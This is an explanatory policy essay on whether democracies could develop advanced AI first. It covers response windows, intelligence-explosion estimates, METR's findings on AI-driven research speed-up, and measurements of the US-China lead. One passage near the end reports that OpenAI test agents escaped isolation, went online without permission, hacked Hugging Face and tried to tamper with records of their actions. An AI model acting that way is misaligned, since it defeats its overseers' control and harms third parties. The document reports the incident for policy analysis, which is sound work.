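# Could democracies be first to develop advanced AI? Resources, regulation and rivalry when the time to respond is uncertain

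## What it would mean for democracies to be first

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. Nobody has built it yet. Several companies are trying, and nearly all of those with a realistic chance are in the United States or China. Whether the first such system is built in a democracy depends partly on who has the chips, talent and money today. It also depends on how long governments have to act once they can see that a large gain in capability is close.

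People care who develops advanced AI first because it could affect both repression and war. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that powerful AI could remove that need. The military worry is that whoever gets a capability first can use it first. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first access. Anthropic has a stake in this argument, since it competes with the Chinese companies it describes and asks for measures that would hold them back. The danger is also not limited to autocracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive,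 Dario Amodei, warns that an automated army would obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and that a government could use one to entrench itself.

### Advanced AI, the frontier and the lead

Writers use several related terms for advanced AI. The most common is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no single definition of AGI because the editors left that to each author. Most contributors had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is a higher standard, which *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, defines as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human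 intelligence in every field. Anthropic writes of "transformative AI" and pictures it as a country of geniuses in a data centre. People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive may simply be using different definitions.

Today's best models are superb at some things and unreliable at others. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard the group sets for its employees. By definition, advanced AI must be able to do most cognitive work, so excelling at mathematics or coding is not enough.

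The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Unreleased systems matter to the definition because companies hold models back. Anthropic sells its Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Outsiders know that these two models exist, but they cannot rank a model that its maker has never announced.

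A lead is how many months earlier one actor reaches a given capability than another. If an American model reaches a certain score in January and a Chinese model does so in August, the lead is seven months. Measuring a lead requires a common scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one attempt, combining many benchmarks into a single number that can be compared over time. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. A lead in months doesn't measure the difference in capability, since six months of fast progress may separate two countries more than two years of slow progress would.

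Compute means both the hardware that trains and runs AI systems and the amount of calculation that hardware can do. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient in developing advanced AI, because developers need it to train models, serve customers, and run experiments to find better methods.

### The response window

The response window starts when a government can see that a decisive gain in capability is near, and ends when its actions can no longer change who is first.

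The window opens when officials can see a signal, such as a jump in test results, a warning from a company, or a model that visibly does AI research on its own. This may be well after the signal first exists. Segal points out that knowledge of the newest models, including their weaknesses, is held mainly by the companies, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. Amodei describes a similar problem from the company side. He writes that for years, policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw a mundane technology, and few would consider more than a hands-off approach. In his account, Mythos Preview made the evidence undeniable.

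The window for governments to respond closes when nothing they can still do would change who develops advanced AI first. This could happen months before anyone finishes building it, because a developer whose systems already speed up its own research might be too far ahead to catch. Governments may never get a chance to respond if the decisive progress happens on unreleased models and no official hears of it in time.

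A government has to decide on an action and carry it out between those two points, and the time this takes is the action's mobilisation time. An action counts only if its mobilisation time fits inside the window. A twelve-month window leaves time for a tighter rule on chip sales that takes four months to write and enforce, but not for a power station that takes four years to build. If officials first spend nine months arguing over whether the signal is real, the chip rule takes thirteen months in total and also misses the window.

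Amodei thinks that policy already moves too slowly for AI. He writes that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses, and he judges recent policy steps to be at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic spent the preceding years asking for laws that oblige companies to disclose safety tests and incidents, and for other measures that would make a later reaction quicker. Disclosure opens the window for a response earlier, and advance preparation shortens the time needed to mobilise.

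The same breakthrough could leave one government a year to respond and another only a month, because one would learn of it sooner. Officials in Washington can ask American companies what they have in the laboratory, while officials in Beijing have to rely on published models and papers, rumour, and whatever their spies can steal.

The "window of opportunity" in Anthropic's paper is different from the response window. It is the chance that American policymakers have in 2026 to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It comes before any decisive gain is in sight, when there is still time for slow measures such as building up an enforcement agency. The response window opens only when the signal appears, and by then slow measures may be worthless unless someone began them earlier.

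### Who could be first

A company in a democracy currently looks most likely to develop advanced AI first. According to TecAdmin, the three big American developers all released new top models within ten days in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 series and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Which of the three is ahead depends on the test, but the leader is American either way. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon to top an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. thezvi notes that Fable leads there only at its most expensive setting, and that one setting down the top models tie at 62. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but finds it bad at software engineering.

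These are private companies, which affects what it can mean for a democracy to be first. Segal contrasts the roughly $3.3 billion the American government put into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with the more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. If a democracy is first in the near future, it will probably be because a company under its laws is first, and how far the government could direct that company is a separate question.

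A democratic government could also run its own project. Public money has driven new technology before, in nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet. But the people who know how to build frontier models now work for AI companies, so the government would have to hire them away or bring the companies into the project.

A third possibility is an alliance of democracies. One already exists in a limited sense, because the most advanced chips depend on firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and none of these countries makes them alone. Developing a model together would require much closer cooperation, but it might be the only way for the smaller members to take part. Segal warns that if models keep needing colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, middle powers such as the European Union,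 Japan and South Korea will never catch up.

The democracies' rivals are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and the Chinese state. Anthropic describes the companies as under the jurisdiction and control of the Chinese Communist Party. Segal describes a policy of "military-civil fusion" that speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. A Chinese company would work quite differently from a Chinese government project, but democracies would not be first if either one developed advanced AI before them.

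The last candidate is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. Its developer could be from any country. If the first advanced AI were open-weight, everyone with enough compute could run it from the day of release, so the developer's country would be first but wouldn't keep much of a lead. Chinese companies have often released open-weight models, but Anthropic reports that they now seem to keep their best ones to themselves. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out in the same fortnight as the American models, is closed.

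### How democratic the leading democracy is

Nearly all of the democratic lead in frontier models depends on one country, so it matters how that country is classified. The standard source is the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of democracy. In an electoral democracy, several parties compete for executive power in free and fair elections, most adults can vote, and people enjoy satisfactory freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and laws that protect civil liberties and treat citizens equally. V-Dem places China in the lowest of its four classes, closed autocracy, which means it has no multiparty elections for the executive.

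Nord and colleagues class the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than fifty years as a liberal one. Its score on their Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and in 2025 alone its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The largest part of the decline was in Congress's power to check the president, a measure that fell by a third in 2025.

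V-Dem marks its classification of the United States with a plus sign, meaning that the country could still belong in the higher class given the margin of error. The election scores have not fallen, but experts reassess them only in election years, so the 2025 figures rest on the 2024 vote. The congressional elections of November 2026 can enter only the next edition. Nord and colleagues cite a harsher judgment from the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who says that the country now has some type of authoritarian government. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), a legal commentary on the V-Dem findings, stays closer to V-Dem's view and says that elections remain free and fair but checks on the executive have weakened severely.

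If V-Dem is right, democracies lead in today's frontier models, but liberal democracies do not. Much of the essential chip industry, however, is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all of which are liberal democracies in the same table. Germany is also a liberal democracy, as is France, though with a minus sign, while the United Kingdom and Canada are electoral democracies with a plus. Segal's list of middle powers also includes India, which V-Dem counts as an electoral autocracy, and the Gulf states, several of which are closed autocracies. An alliance of AI powers friendly to Washington would therefore not be the same as an alliance of democracies.

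How a country is governed when advanced AI arrives matters most. The American score fell this far in two years, and it could rise or fall by as much again within the timelines that most people in the field are debating.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate the claims that democracies will be first, that it matters whether they are, and that they should race to be. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the others, but Anthropic's paper conflates them in its first few paragraphs, which go from the judgement that democracies must lead in AI, to the fact that they already lead in compute, to the policies that would widen the gap.

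The claim that democracies will develop advanced AI first is a forecast. Evidence about chips, companies, laws and speed is relevant to it, and it could be true even if being first turned out to be worth little.

The value of being first is disputed. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Its paper allows that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster across its economy and security services. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges Amodei to specify which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees no demonstration of how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist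 James Fearon argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with an enormous AI-driven advantage therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon's argument limits what being first could achieve between great powers, but does not address the fear of repression at home.

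The same collection contains opposite views on whether to race. Sarah Kreps holds that the dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments may misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage holds that rivalry already makes companies cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as the systems advance. People who want democracies to be first don't have to agree with Kreps. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies in democracies to slow their capability gains together while keeping the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, this might work because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

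The second and third claims do affect the forecast, because governments and companies act on them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI can influence their actions whether or not those beliefs are true. A government that believes the first developer will dominate the rest has a reason to mobilise early, spend heavily and perhaps attack a rival's project. A government that fears an accident more than a rival may slow its own companies down.

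## How fast AI could improve, and how long governments would have to respond

Governments will probably have a long time to respond if AI keeps improving at about today's pace, but could have very little if AI starts to improve itself. In an intelligence explosion, AI that does AI research would speed up progress so much that years of advances would take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen and what might prevent it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research.

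### How AI could speed up its own development

Human researchers today find better ways to build models, with a lot of help from AI. They think of an idea, write the code, run an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next. The feedback loop begins when AI can do all of this itself. A company can then run many copies of its best model as researchers. The copies find improvements, such as an algorithm that produces the same ability with less compute, and the company uses them to build a better or cheaper model. The new model then takes over the research. Because the company now has cleverer researchers, or more of them, the next improvement may come sooner.

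Chan and colleagues focus on software, by which they mean algorithms, data, code and the way a company organises its research. A company can use better software almost immediately. AI can also help design better chips, but manufacturing them and building data centres takes years.

If AI models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI's hardware alone could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that this hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to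 200 million, while frontier companies employ thousands.

### How much of this AI already does

At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that practically all parts of the company use AI. Google reports that AI contributes, to varying degrees, to almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, and all three companies sell the AI they describe.

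People still have to decide which code is worth writing. Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals.

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness in the summer of 2026. It used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to reduce it further. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors spend $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 might have bought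 a 4% speedup from people. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then.

The best outside evidence of an actual speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's investigators had access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

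METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. The benchmarks use tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. When one person works faster, the whole company speeds up by less, particularly if that person then has to wait for compute.

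Another measure of progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate, four more doublings would take about 14 months and raise the time horizon to 432 hours, or about two and a half months of full-time work. This agrees fairly well with Chan and colleagues' tentative projection that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

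There are good reasons to be careful with that projection. Few test tasks are long enough to challenge the best models, so the estimates have become imprecise. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology author Naam objects that real work is messier than the tests, and cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration since 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length, but suspects that the acceleration may be smaller on work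 that is hard to check.

So AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, while people still choose the direction. An intelligence explosion would require AI to do nearly all of the research and each improvement to make the next one come faster.

### Returns to research effort

The second condition depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which measures whether growth in automated research labour outruns diminishing returns. A better model adds to the research workforce, which speeds up progress, but researchers find the easy improvements first, which slows it down. If r is below 1, the slowing effect is stronger and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the effects cancel out and progress continues at a constant rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

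In the model that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of effective research labour. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

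(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Since r is λ divided by β, this is the same as r being above 1.

The estimates of r come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

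Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. At ten times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

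Those 17 months start when AI does all of the research, which has not happened yet. The result also depends heavily on r. The table shows the same calculation for two lower values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% of the one before | 17 months | About 11 times today's |
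| 1.0 | Same as the one before | 40 months | Same as today's |
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the one before | 75 months | Under a third of today's |

All three values of r lie inside the credible intervals for two of the three subfields. Governments might therefore have either 18 months or more than six years to respond over the same nine doublings, and they cannot tell from the historical data which it will be.

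The estimates of r could also be biased. Companies increased their compute enormously over the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some of the progress that looks like better software may have come from more hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings much larger gains at high compute than at low compute. If compute grew more slowly, r would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well they work for much faster growth. In any case, progress must eventually slow because computation has physical limits.

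### What could slow the loop down

The parameter r already accounts for diminishing returns. They are an obstacle in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI may be an exception only because its supply of researchers could grow quickly.

The calculation above leaves out a shortage of compute for experiments. Millions of automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu on whether this shortage would prevent an explosion. The answer depends on how large the experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, progress could continue with a fixed stock of chips. If the tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest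 that software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but other methods work only at large scale.

Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change some code and measure whether training gets faster. The method can be slower in biology, where a model might have to wait weeks for a laboratory result.

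Some research tasks may resist automation. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their usual speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast, which would still be a dramatic gain. In a theoretical analysis, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome bottlenecks like this. But there is no good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. Research judgement is the current candidate, and Anthropic sees a large gap there between its models and people.

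Long training runs are another constraint. A run can take three months or more, and a new model cannot be used in the research until it is ready. In the 17-month calculation, software quality doubles every two weeks by the end, which would be impossible if each doubling required a new three-month run. Developers might avoid this by improving the same model repeatedly, or by making training efficient enough to take much less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

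METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no sign of a major one in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of them, so outsiders can't check it.

### Are there speed limits?

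In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will come much more slowly. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, quotes their case at length in a reply.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on how AI is used. They hold that its benefits and risks come from deployment, and that deployment is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only as far as safety allowed at each step. Much valuable knowledge about medicine or the economy also requires experiments on people, and societies won't let AI run vastly more of them.

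They are sceptical about AI research too. The number of papers doubles in less than two years, but more papers don't necessarily mean more progress, because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The transformer has dominated the field for most of a decade despite its known limitations. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to become established in fields that publish more papers. They expect AI to take a gradually larger part in research, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself.

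The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but its models of AI progress show it becoming very fast. The project rejects the comparison with self-driving cars because a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some in 10 or 20 hours. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because AI learned inefficiently from data, which could improve. It also argues that caution in hospitals does little to slow an intelligence explosion, because the users who matter are the AI companies, which know how to use AI, face little regulation and adopt their own newest models at once.

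Slow deployment matters less for who develops advanced AI first than for what the winner could do with its lead. A company could develop advanced AI years before most hospitals had adopted it. The worry about crowded research is harder to dismiss, because a million AI researchers with the same ideas may not be much better than a thousand. In METR's training contest, the maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

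Experts still disagree about how fast AI could improve. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a November conversation between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that a fixed stock of compute and data could support such a long run of improvements. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning to disappear quickly after that.

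Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows progress. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Surveys of the wider field have given later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cites a 2023 survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. That median was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before.

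Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between their estimates doesn't matter much for policy. Even a 20% chance is high enough that a government should know what it would do.

### What acceleration does to a seven-month lead

An intelligence explosion would turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose two developers are on the same path, 7 months apart, which is about the gap ChinaTalk puts between the United States and China. At today's pace, the follower is 7 months of progress behind.

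Now suppose that the pace rises smoothly to ten times today's over 18 months, so that after t months it is 10^(t/18) times today's. At month 18, the follower is where the leader was at month 11. The gap between them is all the progress that the leader made from month 11 to month 18. Adding up the pace over those 7 months gives

(18 / ln 10) × (10^(18/18) − 10^(11/18)) ≈ 7.82 × (10 − 4.08) ≈ 46 months

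or about 3.9 years of progress at today's pace. The lead is still 7 months on the calendar, but the leader's systems are now as far ahead as today's best models would be of models from almost four years earlier.

The smooth rise is a simplification. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the pace rises slowly at first and most of the increase comes near the end. The leader gets through about six doublings in its last 7 months, so the gap is equivalent to about 2.3 years of progress at today's pace. Real progress would be less regular than either curve. The follower might also fall further behind for lack of compute, or catch up by copying the leader.

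The shape of the curve also affects the response window. Suppose a government reacts only when the pace has doubled. On the smooth path, this happens after about 5 months, leaving nearly 13 months until the pace is ten times today's. On the path that Chan and colleagues calculate, doubling takes over 9 months and leaves fewer than 8. An action with a mobilisation time of ten months would therefore be in time on the smooth path but too late on the other. The lead might become permanent well before the pace has risen tenfold, or it might never become permanent.

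### When governments would find out

Companies use their strongest systems internally before they release them, so governments may not notice an acceleration until months after it begins. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of METR's report, and METR knew them only by codenames. The Indian Express attributes the speed-up to unreleased models like these.

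Outsiders who relied on public models would have seen less acceleration. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and the unreleased models raised METR's figure to 1.9. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record alone was consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. According to the same post, the finding surprised specialists, including METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR now thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. If that is right, an early signal has already appeared, and the public learned of it because one company invited investigators in.

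The public could not see most of the evidence about the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders and policymakers struggle to tell how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic redacted the causes of the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A detailed public report would inform Chinese companies as well as the US Congress, so the details may have to go to governments in confidence.

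Officials also cannot rely on a company's assurances alone. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a small staff survey and neglected the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it. METR also depends on the companies. It takes no payment from them and is funded by donations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that they give it access and free use of their models.

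Warning signs have prompted governments to act before, but only to a limited extent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 of them were given tasks to do in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, lists what had happened in Washington by October: a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, testimony to the Senate, and a White House event where AI companies promised to police themselves. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* also links to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar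 that would ban superintelligence. But the companies' promises were voluntary, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Officials paid attention within three months, but they were responding to a dramatic hack with a known victim, which is much harder to overlook than a change in the pace of research.

Government procedures also have delays that don't shrink when technology speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine. The American drug regulator met to consider emergency authorisation of the vaccine almost a month after the company announced the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI software would improve more in the final month of the 17-month calculation above than it now does in six months.

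Chan and colleagues want governments to require regular reports from frontier companies before any explosion starts. Existing rules either do not properly cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure. Under the proposal, companies would tell governments and independent auditors what share of their research is done by AI, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. The spending figures would help to estimate r. Companies would also report incidents involving internal systems and explain how they decide to use those systems more widely. Governments could go further and have outsiders evaluate a model before its developer uses it internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations. Chan and colleagues warn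 that if stronger powers to control research are badly designed, a government could abuse them to slow down every company except its favourite.

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend that governments agree in advance on triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's closest published figure to the second trigger is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which was 26% in August 2026. That share had risen by 5 percentage points a month since March, and at the same rate it would pass half in January 2027.

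## How large the democracies' lead is and what it rests on

The best publicly available American models are probably four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. No other democracy has a model at the frontier, so the American lead is also the democracies' lead. It rests mainly on chips, since American companies have far more compute than Chinese companies. Chinese companies stay as close as they do by buying or renting American chips and by training on the answers of American models.

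### How people measure the lead

Epoch AI has the longest record, and on its Capabilities Index every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests, some of them secret, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated at the time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, on two different indices.

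Other measures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes such a comparison for cybersecurity, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) makes one from general benchmark scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and a Bloomberg Intelligence report, summarised in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), both give the gap between the two countries as a percentage of a score.

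| Source | What it compares | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch's general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
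| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |
| Stanford | Top Chinese and American models, March 2026 | Votes by users | 2.7% |
| The Business Times | Top Chinese and American models, October 2026 | LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles | 3% |

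To get from test scores to months, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then looks for the date when American models had the ability that the Chinese model has now. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12 times better (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). It would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

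### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A company can train its model towards a public benchmark but not towards one it has never seen. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. It solved 97% of the problems in a mathematics competition, against 100% for GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Similarly, *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

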